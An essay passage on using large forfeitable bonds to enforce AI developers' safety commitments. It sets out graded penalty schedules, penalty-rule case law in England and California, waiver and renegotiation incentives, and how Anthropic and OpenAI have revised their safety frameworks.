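A 90 per cent chance of losing $20 million and a 1.8 per cent chance of losing $1 billion both have an expected cost of $18 million. The smaller sum is preferable partly because the developer has to set aside much less money and a panel will be less afraid of making a mistake. Managers who expect to leave within two years may also ignore a remote disaster but will notice a bill that arrives every quarter. Kaplow adds in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that fines impose risk on everyone they fail to deter. It can be worth spending more on enforcement than deterrence alone would justify, because fewer people then offend and bear that risk.

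Research on crime gives this some support. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more reliably than the severity of the punishment. Hawaii tried giving people on probation a few days in jail for every violation, instead of ignoring many violations and then imposing a long sentence. In a randomised trial reported in 2009, people in this programme were 55 per cent less likely to be arrested over the following year than others on probation. But in 2016, a larger trial at four sites on the American mainland found no such reduction in arrests.

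A small penalty can also make a breach seem acceptable. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents about $3 for collecting a child late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they didn't fall when the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. A developer could treat a fine for late safety reports the same way.

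A small penalty cannot outweigh a large gain, even if the penalty is certain. Small, nearly automatic charges therefore suit missed deadlines and short lapses, but the most profitable breaches still require large forfeits.

### A schedule for a $1 billion bond

The sums below are illustrative. After any forfeiture, the developer would have to restore the bond to $1 billion within 30 days, so that a full bond was at stake for its next model.

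| Grade | Breach | Forfeit | Cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A required report is up to 30 days late | $100,000 a day from the due date | Delivering it stops the charge |
| 2 | A report is more than 30 days late, or a required test record is missing | $25 million, plus any daily charge under grade 1 | Ten business days after notice avoids the $25 million, twice in three years |
| 3 | Required safeguards are missing while staff use a model | $50 million, plus $1 million a day from the start, up to $150 million | Half the forfeit if the developer reports the lapse within five days of discovering it and fixes it within ten more |
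| 4 | The developer releases a model without required tests or safeguards, or a thief takes the weights because a promised control was missing | $400 million, plus $10 million a day until the developer ends outside access, up to $800 million | None |
| 5 | The developer commits a grade 3 or 4 breach and falsifies or destroys evidence about it | The whole bond | None |

A third breach of grade 1 or 2 within a year would be treated as one grade higher. If weights were stolen, the daily charge would normally accrue until it reached the maximum, because nobody can end the thief's access.

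The amount forfeited rises sharply from one grade to the next, so a developer will fight to be placed in the lower grade. A smooth scale isn't necessarily better. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) shows that the best penalty can sometimes jump even when harm rises gradually. The greater danger is that a sympathetic panel will choose a lower grade, as the Old Bailey juries did. The schedule limits this danger by defining the grades with facts, such as a date or whether anyone outside the company had access, rather than with words like "serious".

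Suppose a safety report due on 31 March arrives on 18 April. At $100,000 a day, the developer forfeits $1.8 million, and there is hardly anything to argue about. If the only penalty were a single billion-dollar forfeit, a panel would look for any excuse to find no breach, and a court would probably refuse to enforce the sum if the panel did find one. The daily charge should be enough if the report is late because the people writing it were busy, but not if it contains bad news that would delay a $50 million launch, since the developer would happily pay $1.8 million to launch first. The terms should therefore forbid the release of any model whose safety report is overdue, which would make the early launch a grade 4 breach.

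The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would fall under grade 3, because it concerned safeguards for OpenAI's internal use of the model. If OpenAI had used the model without required safeguards for 60 days, the forfeit would be $110 million. A panel that was 60 per cent sure of a breach and weighed errors as in the first table would order that forfeit, but not one of $1 billion. The panel would still have to decide what the framework required.

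Suppose a developer gains $300 million by releasing a model to the public without its required safeguards and leaving it available for several months. The forfeit reaches $800 million after 40 days. With p at 0.378, the expected loss is about $302 million, only just enough to deter the release. Forfeiting the whole bond would raise the expected loss to $378 million, so keeping $200 million in reserve for grade 5 lowers it by about $76 million. The smaller forfeit would make up that difference only if it raised the chance that the panel confirms a detected breach from 70 to about 88 per cent.

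The $200 million gives the developer a reason not to hide what it did. Suppose falsifying the logs would cut the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.5. If every breach cost $1 billion, falsifying them would reduce the developer's expected loss from $378 million to $315 million. Under the schedule, it would raise the expected loss from $302 million to $315 million. But if it cut the chance of detection to 0.4, the expected loss would be $252 million, and hiding the breach would pay even under the schedule.

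The risk of false forfeiture also weakens the deterrent. If a compliant developer had a 2 per cent chance of losing the same $800 million, breaching would add only $286 million to its expected loss, and it would release the model. Raising the grade 4 maximum to $850 million would barely restore the deterrent, but a developer that had already released the model would then have only $150 million more to lose by falsifying its logs.

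## Will courts enforce the forfeiture?

If a panel orders a developer to forfeit $800 million, the developer can still argue in court that the sum is a penalty. Under the penalty rule, courts refuse to enforce a payment for breach of contract if the amount is far out of proportion to the interest it protects. Safety bonds are vulnerable to this argument because the parties choose a sum that exceeds what the developer could gain, and the public trust that collects it may have lost no money.

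### How English courts dismantled the penal bond

By the early 1500s, English creditors often secured a promise with a penal bond, which worked much like the imagined safety bond. A builder might sign a bond for £200 that became void if he finished a £100 job by midsummer. If he finished a day late, he owed £200, and the customer didn't have to prove any loss.

The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi; ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* (2015) explains that the common law courts enforced these bonds as written. The Court of Chancery thought the parties had only wanted security for a real loss, so it stopped creditors from collecting if the debtor paid damages, interest and costs. A statute of 1696 (often dated 1697) let creditors have their actual loss assessed in the common law courts, and another in 1705 let debtors pay that loss into court as a defence.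 Parliament had framed both as conveniences for creditors, but by the end of the eighteenth century judges treated the procedure as compulsory, so a creditor could recover only its actual loss from the breach.

If a court treated a safety bond the same way, the $1 billion would only be an upper limit on what the trust could recover. The trust would have to prove its own loss from an untested release, and that loss might be a few thousand dollars in legal fees. Losing that amount would do little to deter a developer that stood to gain $300 million.

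Chancery did recognise one helpful exception in 1720, when Lord Macclesfield declined to give relief from forfeitures that were "never intended by way of compensation, for there can be none". A forfeiture for breaking a promise to keep a dangerous model off the market is of this kind, because paying a trust afterwards doesn't make anyone safe. The Supreme Court cited his remark in 2015, when it loosened the penalty rule.

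### The English test since 2015

For a century before that, English judges mostly followed *Dunlop v New Garage* (1915). A garage had agreed to pay the tyre maker Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below the list price. Lord Dunedin distinguished a genuine estimate of the loss from a sum meant to frighten the other side into performing. A sum was a penalty if it was extravagant compared with the greatest provable loss, and was presumed to be one if the same amount was due for serious and trifling breaches alike. Difficulty in estimating the loss didn't count against a clause. One discounted tyre could hardly have cost Dunlop £5, but the House of Lords upheld the sum because repeated undercutting would have disrupted the company's whole distribution system.

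A $1 billion forfeit would probably have failed Lord Dunedin's tests, since it could hardly be called an estimate of the trust's loss. Under the Supreme Court's newer, more lenient test, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest of the innocent party" in having the promise kept. The clause may deter a breach, but the innocent party has no legitimate interest in punishment for its own sake.

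The court applied this to two very different contracts. In one, Talal Makdessi had sold part of a large Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it, but kept helping a rival. Under the contract, he lost up to $44 million in further payments and had to sell his remaining shares at a price that excluded goodwill. The company had settled its own claim against him for $500,000. The judges upheld both clauses because the buyer had paid for his loyalty, and no one could say what the business was worth without it.

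Barry Beavis overstayed a two-hour limit in a free car park by 56 minutes, and the operator, ParkingEye, charged him £85. ParkingEye lost nothing when drivers overstayed, and the charges were its income. The court still found that it had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces for the landowner, the shops, their customers and the public.

A judge would apply the test to a safety bond in three steps.

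1. Does the money fall due because of a breach? It does, so the penalty rule applies.
2. Does the trust have an interest in the promise beyond compensation? It exists to protect the public from dangerous models. The contract should record this purpose, because a court normally considers only facts that both sides knew or could have known.
3. Was the sum out of all proportion to that interest when the parties signed? A later disaster can't rescue an excessive sum, and a lucky escape doesn't make a reasonable one excessive.

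At the third step, the trust could start from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If skipping a test adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion. A judge might distrust the numbers, but the calculation would at least be evidence that someone had considered proportion. In the full judgment, published by The National Archives, two of the judges also wrote of a "strong initial presumption" in favour of terms negotiated between well-advised parties of similar bargaining power.

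No such calculation would justify forfeiting $1 billion for a late report, which is why the graduated schedule is useful evidence. If the sum is excessive, English courts refuse to enforce the clause at all, rather than reducing the sum to a reasonable one, and leave the innocent party to claim ordinary damages. The schedule should therefore put each grade in a separate clause, so that a mistake in one doesn't endanger the others.

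A court could still refuse to enforce the forfeiture even if the billion is handed over at signing. A seller of land can usually keep a buyer's 10 per cent deposit without showing any loss, but in *Workers Trust v Dojap* (1993) a bank selling land in Jamaica took 25 per cent. The Privy Council, Jamaica's final court of appeal, held that a seller needed special circumstances to justify asking for more than the customary 10 per cent. The bank had none, so it had to return the whole deposit, less any damages it could prove. Safety bonds have no customary size and no purchase price on which to base a percentage.

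Even if the forfeit isn't a penalty, an English judge may be able to grant relief against forfeiture, which gives the party in breach another chance, subject to conditions. Under *Shiloh Spinners v Harding* (1973), relief is available only if the forfeiture mainly serves to secure a result that the court can still bring about. A developer that misses a reporting deadline can still deliver the report and pay compensation, but it can't undo the release of a model. The House of Lords refused relief in that case because the breaches were wilful. The power mostly concerns property rights, so the developer would have to show that it still had a property right in the money in escrow.

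### American courts look for a loss

Section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts requires an agreed sum to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Its second paragraph, on bonds, is worse for the trust because if a bond sets a penalty, the beneficiary can't recover more than the loss caused by the failure of the condition. English debtors had much the same protection by 1800.

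Section 2-718 of the Uniform Commercial Code sets a similar test for sales of goods, under which courts also consider whether the injured party could get an adequate remedy another way. A safety promise isn't a sale, so the trust could cite that section only by analogy.

*Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947) could count against enforcing a bond that depends on certificates. A company had agreed to supply dried eggs to the government and to pay a fixed sum if the eggs hadn't passed inspection by a set date. The inspection certificates were late, but the eggs were ready when the government wanted them shipped. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the charge because that kind of delay couldn't have caused any loss. A developer that released a model before it passed the required test, but passed later, would cite this case. The trust would reply that the public had been at risk in the meantime.

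In California, under section 1671(b) of the Civil Code, a developer challenging the forfeiture clause must prove that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. But Justice Werdegar explained in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan Assn* (1998) that a sum is generally unreasonable if it bears no reasonable relationship to the actual damages the parties could have anticipated. A clause meant to encourage performance can still be valid if the sum is also a reasonable attempt to anticipate losses.

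Robert and Marlene Ridgley borrowed $2.3 million against a house they were building to sell. After the first six months they could repay early without charge, unless they had been more than 15 days late with a payment or had defaulted in some other way. They were late, and the lender charged them six months' interest, about $113,000. The lender described the charge as an ordinary prepayment fee that it had offered to waive on conditions. The court called it a penalty for lateness, even though the loan was for business, and agreed with the trial judge, who had ordered the lender to return the money.

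Section 3275 of the same code gives a separate right to relief from forfeiture, except after a grossly negligent, wilful or fraudulent breach. A developer that knowingly released an untested model would probably lose that right. Section 1671(b) has no such exception, though, and in *Freedman v. The Rector* (1951) California's Supreme Court let a buyer who had wilfully backed out of a land purchase recover whatever he had paid beyond the seller's loss.

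### When the public bears the risk

The people an untested model endangers are not parties to the contract. If the model turns out to be harmless, nobody has suffered a loss that a court could measure, however large a risk the developer took. The tests differ in how far they let a court consider that risk.

| Test | What the judge compares the sum with | Does risk to the public count? |
|---|---|---|
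| *Dunlop* | The greatest loss the beneficiary could prove | Hardly, although a wider interest saved the £5 |
| *Makdessi* and *ParkingEye* | The beneficiary's legitimate interest | Probably, through the trust's purpose |
| *Workers Trust* | A customary deposit | Perhaps, as a special circumstance |
| Restatement, first paragraph | Expected or actual loss | Only if the court treats it as the beneficiary's loss |
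| Restatement, bond paragraph | The loss that actually followed | No, unless harm occurs and counts as the beneficiary's loss |
| California, section 1671(b) | The damages the parties could have anticipated | Doubtful for a private trust |

A government can more easily claim a public loss as its own. In 1904 the House of Lords considered a contract under which a Scottish shipbuilder owed Spain £500 a week for each torpedo-boat destroyer it delivered late. The builder argued that warships earn no money, and that these would have been sunk anyway if delivered on time. According to Casemine's *Clydebank Engineering Co v. Castaneda*, the Lords called the second argument "absurd" and upheld the sum, which the builder had proposed in its own tender. A developer that proposes the size of its own bond would also find it harder to call the sum oppressive. In 1968 South Dakota's Supreme Court let the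 state keep $210 for each day that a contractor was late with a new highway, although nobody could measure the public's loss from the delay.

A private trust would need to rely on *ParkingEye* to enforce the forfeiture. Estates Gazette's *ParkingEye Ltd v Beavis* reports that the Court of Appeal was willing to justify the charge by factors that were "social as well as commercial". But ParkingEye also had a business to run, and its £85 charge was close to what local councils charged. A billion dollars owed to a charity that has lost nothing would be much harder to justify on those grounds.

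The parties could ensure that a breach causes the trust a loss of its own by writing rules that require it to respond with emergency tests, public warnings and extra disease surveillance, at its own expense. If the trust had estimated before signing that this response would cost $60 million, an American court could accept that figure as a reasonable forecast of its loss. That might justify the forfeit for a short lapse in safeguards, but $60 million is much too little to deter a release worth $300 million.

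### Posner's doubts about the rule

In *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985), Carborundum had guaranteed to ship 22,500 tons of its abrasive powder to Lake River for bagging, and to pay the full price of about $533,000 even if it shipped less. The powder was used in steelmaking, and when demand for steel collapsed, Carborundum shipped only 12,000 tons. Lake River claimed the remaining $241,000. Judge Posner questioned whether courts should protect large companies from this sort of promise.

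Posner argued that agreeing to a penalty makes a company's promise more credible, and that some worthwhile contracts might never be made otherwise. A developer would post a safety bond for the same reason. One objection is that penalties discourage efficient breaches. Suppose breaking a contract would cost one side $12,000 and earn the other $20,000. Under ordinary damages, the party in breach would pay the $12,000 and still be $8,000 better off, and the other side would be no worse off. A $25,000 penalty would prevent the breach, and the $8,000 gain would be lost. Posner answered that competent companies can weigh that possible loss when they sign.

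He applied the penalty rule anyway, because a federal court deciding a case under Illinois law has to follow the Illinois courts. The clause failed because it ignored the money Lake River saved by not bagging powder it never received. If the customer had breached on the first day, Lake River would have received about four times the profit it expected from the whole contract. In a later opinion, the same court compared agreeing on damages in advance to partly settling a dispute, which judges usually favour, but it still treated the rule as binding.

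The efficient-breach argument is weak against a safety bond because it assumes damages cover everyone's loss. Suppose an untested release earns the developer $300 million, costs the trust nothing and imposes an expected loss of $1 billion on the public. Damages would be zero, so the developer would go ahead despite an expected net loss to society of $700 million.

The penalty rule has better defences. In *Makdessi*, Lord Hodge pointed out that small businesses often can't negotiate their terms, that most legal systems have a similar rule, and that the English version applies only to egregious clauses. The point about small businesses has little force for a company like OpenAI, but Lord Hodge didn't want to exempt powerful parties because courts would then have to hear expensive arguments about who was powerful. Melvin Eisenberg argued in 1995 that people agree to penalties too readily because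 they don't expect to break their promises. A laboratory confident about its next model could easily make that mistake.

In 1978, Kenneth Clarkson, Roger Miller and Timothy Muris worried instead that a party who would profit from a breach might quietly help cause it. A trust could do this by obstructing the outside testers until the developer lost patience.

### Ways round the rule

The most reliable way to make a forfeiture enforceable is to have a statute require the bond. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railway company had deposited $100,000 with Rhode Island as security for finishing a line by the start of 1872. The company went bankrupt with the line unfinished, and its bankruptcy assignees tried to recover the money. The US Supreme Court let Rhode Island keep all of it, without proof of loss, because the legislature had required the deposit as a condition of letting the company build.

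A legislature would need to state clearly that the whole sum is forfeited, since courts interpret some official bonds as covering only actual loss. The developer might then argue that the forfeiture was an unconstitutionally excessive fine. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court wouldn't let the government keep the entire $357,144 that a traveller had failed to declare, because taking it all was grossly disproportionate to the offence. California's SB 53 doesn't require a bond, so *Clark v. Barnard* wouldn't support enforcing one that a developer posted voluntarily.

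Without a statute, the parties might draft the contract so that the payment doesn't depend on a breach, because English law applies the penalty rule only to payments for breaking a contract. The rule applies if the developer promises not to release an untested model and agrees to pay $800 million if it does, but it may not apply if the developer makes no such promise and agrees to pay $800 million on any untested release. In *Edgeworth v Ramblas*, an English court relied on this distinction to uphold a fee due on a specified event. Judges can still intervene if the arrangement is a disguised punishment. The second wording also makes the $800 million a price for releasing an untested model, much as the Israeli day-care fines seem to have become a price for picking children up late.

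Australia's High Court rejected the distinction between sums owed for breach of contract and sums owed on other events in 2012. California's courts look at a clause's "true function", a test the California Supreme Court stated in *Garrett v. Coast & Southern* (1973). The lender in that case had claimed that its borrowers could choose between paying on time and paying extra interest. California does enforce a payment that leaves a party with a realistic choice between two ways of performing, but the sum in a safety bond is supposed to be so large that no sensible developer would choose to pay it.

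Alternatively, the developer could pay the trust $1 billion outright and earn it back by keeping its promises. *Makdessi* offers some support, since Makdessi lost payments that he would have earned by staying loyal. But the buyer was paying him for a business, whereas this developer would only get back its own money. Bird & Bird's *Obligations under lease were out of all proportion to landlords legitimate interests* describes a 2017 High Court case about a comparable arrangement for a shop leased by the fashion company Vivienne Westwood. The landlord had agreed to a reduced rent, but after any breach it could withdraw the reduction and charge the full rent, backdated to the beginning. The court held that this was an unenforceable penalty. *Ridgley* rules out the same approach in California.

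A true reward would be legally safer. If a government offered a developer $1 billion of public money for keeping its promises for three years, and the developer broke them, it would fail to earn the money. But taxpayers may not want to pay an AI company for doing what it had already said it would do.

With an on-demand guarantee, the trust gets the money before any judge considers the penalty rule, but it may not be able to keep it. In *Cargill v Bangladesh Sugar* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that a beneficiary who collects on a performance bond must normally return anything beyond its actual loss. A trust that suffered no loss might have to return the whole billion. The contract could exclude this duty in clear words, but the developer would then argue that the exclusion made the payment a penalty.

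The last possibility is to choose a law more favourable to enforcement. Californian courts usually respect a reasonable choice of foreign law, but not if it conflicts with a fundamental policy of a state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute. For a developer based in San Francisco, that state would be California, and it is uncertain whether California's limits on penalties count as such a policy when both parties are large organisations. Arbitration in London would reduce the risk, because courts rarely correct an arbitrator's legal mistakes. The parties could also choose German law. Germany's civil code lets judges reduce an excessive penalty, but its commercial code denies this protection to merchants who promised the penalty in the course of business. Judges there have still cut extreme penalties on grounds of good faith.

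### The billion-dollar bond in London and California

Suppose the developer in the original example releases its model in month 14, with the outside test half done, and the panel orders forfeiture of the full $1 billion.

| Question | English law | Californian law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove that the sum is a penalty? | The developer | The developer |
| What can justify the sum? | The trust's interest in preventing untested releases | Damages that the parties could have anticipated |
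| Does it matter that every breach costs the same? | Yes, a good deal | Yes, a good deal |
| What does the trust get if the clause fails? | Its own provable loss | Its own provable loss |

The bond's greatest weakness in England is that it sets the same sum for every breach. A judge would ask what the trust could have taken for a missing test log, even if the developer had done something much worse. The graduated schedule solves most of this problem, and its forfeit of up to $800 million for an untested release would have a reasonable chance of being enforced.

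In California the main weakness is that the trust suffers no loss, and a better schedule can't change that. The state could fix this with a short law making safety bonds enforceable whatever the beneficiary has lost, because statutes that govern particular kinds of contract override section 1671.

If a court refused to enforce the forfeiture, the trust could still ask it to order the developer to withdraw the model. Courts are more willing to make such orders when damages are an inadequate remedy, and here damages would be close to nothing. But the order would come after the release, and a developer that expected no consequence beyond having to withdraw the model would have little reason not to release it.

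The earlier calculations used 0.9 for e, the chance that a court enforces the forfeit. That looks optimistic for a sum this large. Suppose e is 0.7 under English law and 0.3 under Californian law. With no waiver, the expected loss from an $800 million forfeit falls from $302 million to about $235 million in England and $101 million in California, and neither is enough to deter a breach worth $300 million to the developer. Raising the chance of detection from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the English figure to about $314 million, which is enough. In California, the expected loss would reach only $240 million even if detection were certain and the panel never missed a breach.

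## What stops the beneficiary from letting the developer off?

A court that upholds an $800 million forfeit allows the public trust to collect it but doesn't require it to. The developer can still ask the trust to waive it, and can offer money, access to its next model or support for a law the trust wants. Earlier calculations put the chance of a waiver, w, at either a half or zero, and zero would be very hard to achieve.

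Economists call a threat renegotiation-proof if the parties who could drop it can't all gain by doing so when the time comes to carry it out. If they can all gain, a developer will expect them to drop the threat, so it deters very little from the start.

Suppose forfeiture costs the developer B and is worth v to the trust. If v is less than B, both are better off if the developer instead pays the trust an amount between v and B. A trust that keeps the forfeited $1 billion might expect to spend $30 million on lawyers and to lose cooperation that it values at $150 million. Forfeiture is then worth $820 million to the trust, so the developer can save at most 18 per cent by settling. The developer can get a much better deal if the harm falls on outsiders, or if nobody receives the forfeited money.

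### Selling permission and sharing the forfeit

Suppose a developer with a $1 billion bond wants to release a model before an outside test is finished. The early release is worth $300 million to the developer and would cost the trust $100 million in, say, emergency tests and public warnings. With p at 0.378, the developer won't risk a breach, so it asks for permission. Both sides gain at any price between $100 million and $300 million, and if they split the gain equally, the price is $200 million.

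Now suppose the release also causes an expected $2 billion of harm to the public. Neither side pays for that, so it doesn't affect the price. The developer and the trust each gain $100 million, and society as a whole loses $1.8 billion. A $10 billion bond wouldn't prevent this, because a release with the trust's consent isn't a breach, so the panel has nothing to decide.

A public trust is supposed to treat the public's loss as its own. If it did, it would ask for at least $2.1 billion, and there would be no deal. But its trustees could persuade themselves that $200 million of safety research would do more good than the second half of one test.

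If the holder must destroy any forfeited money, a term meant to stop the trust from profiting by false claims, the trust has a different reason to let the developer off. Once the panel has found a breach, the trust gains nothing from destroying the $1 billion, and both sides would rather share it. An equal split reduces the developer's expected loss from a breach from $378 million to $189 million, which makes the breach worth $300 million profitable. If the trust settles for only $100 million, the expected loss falls to about $38 million.

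Giving the money to a third party, such as a fund for disease surveillance, solves this problem if the fund has its own legal right to it. The fund would lose whatever the developer kept, so the three would have no joint gain to share. However, the fund would not prevent the sale of permission, because it receives nothing from a developer that complies and so would consent in return for part of the $200 million.

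### Can the parties tie their own hands?

In *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (1990), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole studied a worker whose pay depends on results to give him a reason to work hard. After he has done the work, but before anyone knows the results, the uncertain pay can no longer motivate him. A worker who dislikes risk would then accept a smaller fixed sum, and the employer would save money by offering it. But a worker who expects that offer has little reason to work hard.

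Fudenberg and Tirole found that no contract could then guarantee hard work. In equilibrium, the worker sometimes works hard and sometimes slacks. The employer can't tell which, so it offers a choice between safe pay, which suits a worker who slacked, and risky pay, which suits one who worked hard.

The trust and the developer have a similar opportunity to settle between a model's release and the panel's ruling. A guilty developer would pay to close the case, and so would an innocent one, because the panel might rule against it by mistake. If the trust settles every claim for $50 million, a developer facing a claim pays the same whether or not it broke its promise.

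In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988), Mathias Dewatripont asked whether a contract with an outsider could make a threat more credible. For example, a company might try to deter a competitor by signing a contract with its workers' union that would make backing down expensive. If the company and the union know the same things, they will rewrite the contract as soon as it hurts them both. But if one of them has private information, renegotiation can fail, and part of the threat remains credible.

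In the bond example, suppose the early release is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $300 million, and only the developer knows which. The trust asks for just under $300 million, because making about $200 million half the time is better than making $20 million for sure by asking for $120 million. A developer whose release is worth only $120 million won't pay that price, so it keeps its promise. Private information therefore protects the promise only when the developer has less to gain from breaking it.

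American courts have generally refused to hold parties to a promise never to change their contract, so the developer and the trust could probably still change the bond after agreeing not to. "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote in 1919. Christine Jolls argued in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments* (1997) that the law should let people bind themselves in this way, because a change that both want later can hurt both at the start if they expect it. But even if courts adopted her view, someone would have to object to the change, and neither the developer nor the trust would, having just agreed to it.

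A third party with its own rights would have a reason to object. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, two parties can't take away a benefit promised to a third if a term of the promise forbids it. With such a term, the surveillance fund could stop the developer and the trust from sharing the forfeit.

### Loans and budget deficits

Michael Roberts and Amir Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, examined loan agreements between American public companies and their lenders. The parties renegotiated more than 90 per cent of the long-term loans before they were due, often early on, and made large changes to the amount, interest rate or length of the loan. Few of these changes followed distress or default.

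Much of this renegotiation is probably efficient. Roberts and Sufi found that the main causes were new information about the borrower and changes in credit and stock markets. A lender that eases its terms risks its own money, so it has good reason to do so only when the change makes sense. But a trust that lets a developer skip a safety test mostly puts other people at risk. The evidence that long loan contracts seldom stay unchanged therefore doesn't show that changes to a safety bond would be harmless.

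The European Union once designed something much like a safety bond for its members. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, it could require a euro country that failed to correct a budget deficit above 3 per cent of GDP to make an interest-free deposit of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP a year, or up to about €11 billion for Germany. If the deficit was still excessive after two years, the deposit would normally become a fine. The member states' finance ministers voted on each step.

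In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving France and Germany to the last stage before sanctions under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact. Too few ministers voted for this, and the ministers agreed to suspend the procedure instead. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and other ministers could expect to need the same leniency one day. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the ministers couldn't suspend the procedure that way, but the court couldn't make them adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the member states loosened the pact.

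Under a 2011 reform meant to make fines nearly automatic, a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers rejected it within ten days. In July 2016 the ministers agreed that Spain and Portugal hadn't taken effective action on their deficits, which exposed Spain to a fine of up to about €2.2 billion. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, citing both countries' reforms and difficult economic conditions, and the ministers accepted. The 2011 reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still choose not to recommend one.

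By then the EU had never fined a country for an excessive deficit. It had fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending, but that fine was much smaller than one for an excessive deficit would have been, and the offence was much clearer.

The leniency may have been reasonable. A fine would have added to the deficit it was meant to punish, and Germany's deficit was back under 3 per cent by 2006 without one. A developer could make a similar argument to a trust, saying that a billion-dollar forfeit would come out of its safety budget.

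### When the developer rewrites the promise

A developer doesn't need a waiver if it can change the promise. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did this in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety framework, which many other companies had used as a template.

The earlier text, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If a model needed stronger security that Anthropic couldn't provide immediately, the company would pause training on any model at least as capable until it could. A footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

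Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic commits to stop or delay | When it can't provide the required security | For a highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures |
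| Status of future safety goals | Required safeguards, with the footnote's exception | Public goals that are not "hard commitments" |
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body | The same |
| When the public sees a change | Before it takes effect | On or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but nobody could say for certain whether the models had crossed them. Governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth rather than safety. And a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards. Anthropic said it could have defined the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

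Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capabilities that would force a slowdown, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. A bond would increase that pressure by putting a billion dollars at stake.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace the history of the footnote. The first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and the second broadened it. They point out that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some models it uses only internally. They were critical at first, particularly of the loss of the pause commitment, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company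 wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will weaken their promises without adding the reports.

OpenAI's framework says that the company may lower its own requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to prove that they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this exception as a response to a changing landscape.

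These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even if a competitor was only on track to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides whether they have been met, and the other company's behaviour sets the minimum. If each of ten competitors has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing such a model during a three-year bond, the chance that at least one does is 89 per cent. A developer could then expect to use the exception before its bond expired. A bond could keep the exception but require the developer to prove to the panel that every condition holds before relaxing anything.

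### Why the bond must fix the text

Suppose Anthropic had posted a $1 billion bond in 2025 on its promise to pause. If the bond had referred to the policy "as amended", the February revision would have removed the trigger without a breach, a payment or anyone else's consent. If the bond had specified version 2.2, Anthropic could still have published the revision without forfeiting the money, but it would have forfeited it by training a model that version 2.2 forbade.

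Attaching the whole of version 2.2 would be a mistake, though, because it includes the board's right to change the policy and the footnote about competitors. In another footnote, Anthropic says it will follow the judgment of its chief executive or the officer responsible for the policy where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous. The bond should copy the promises and either omit these provisions or rewrite them so that an outsider decides.

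Like OpenAI, Anthropic has more than one framework. Gallagher reports that just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to comply with it. A bond on "the framework required by law" would have secured compliance with the thinner one.

Anthropic often revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The changelog in version 3.4, dated July 2026, lists nine versions since September 2023, four of them from the months after the February rewrite. Two of those four changed the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, a threshold Anthropic says has been difficult to pin down. Under the latest wording, a model doesn't cross it if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors are slowing research enough to keep overall progress steady. On a page listing the versions up to May, Anthropic (2026) calls the earlier of the two changes a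 clarification.

According to the same page, Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. Longer intervals may well produce better tests, as Anthropic said. But under the schedule suggested earlier, a three-day delay would cost $300,000, and a developer shouldn't be able to avoid the next charge by moving the deadline.

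On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, an ability that was then a threshold for stronger safeguards. It added that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold and kept a more demanding one. A fixed text would have prevented Anthropic from raising the threshold just as its models approached it.

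Some revisions make a policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. A bond can let the developer add promises whenever it likes but require someone else's consent to remove or replace one.

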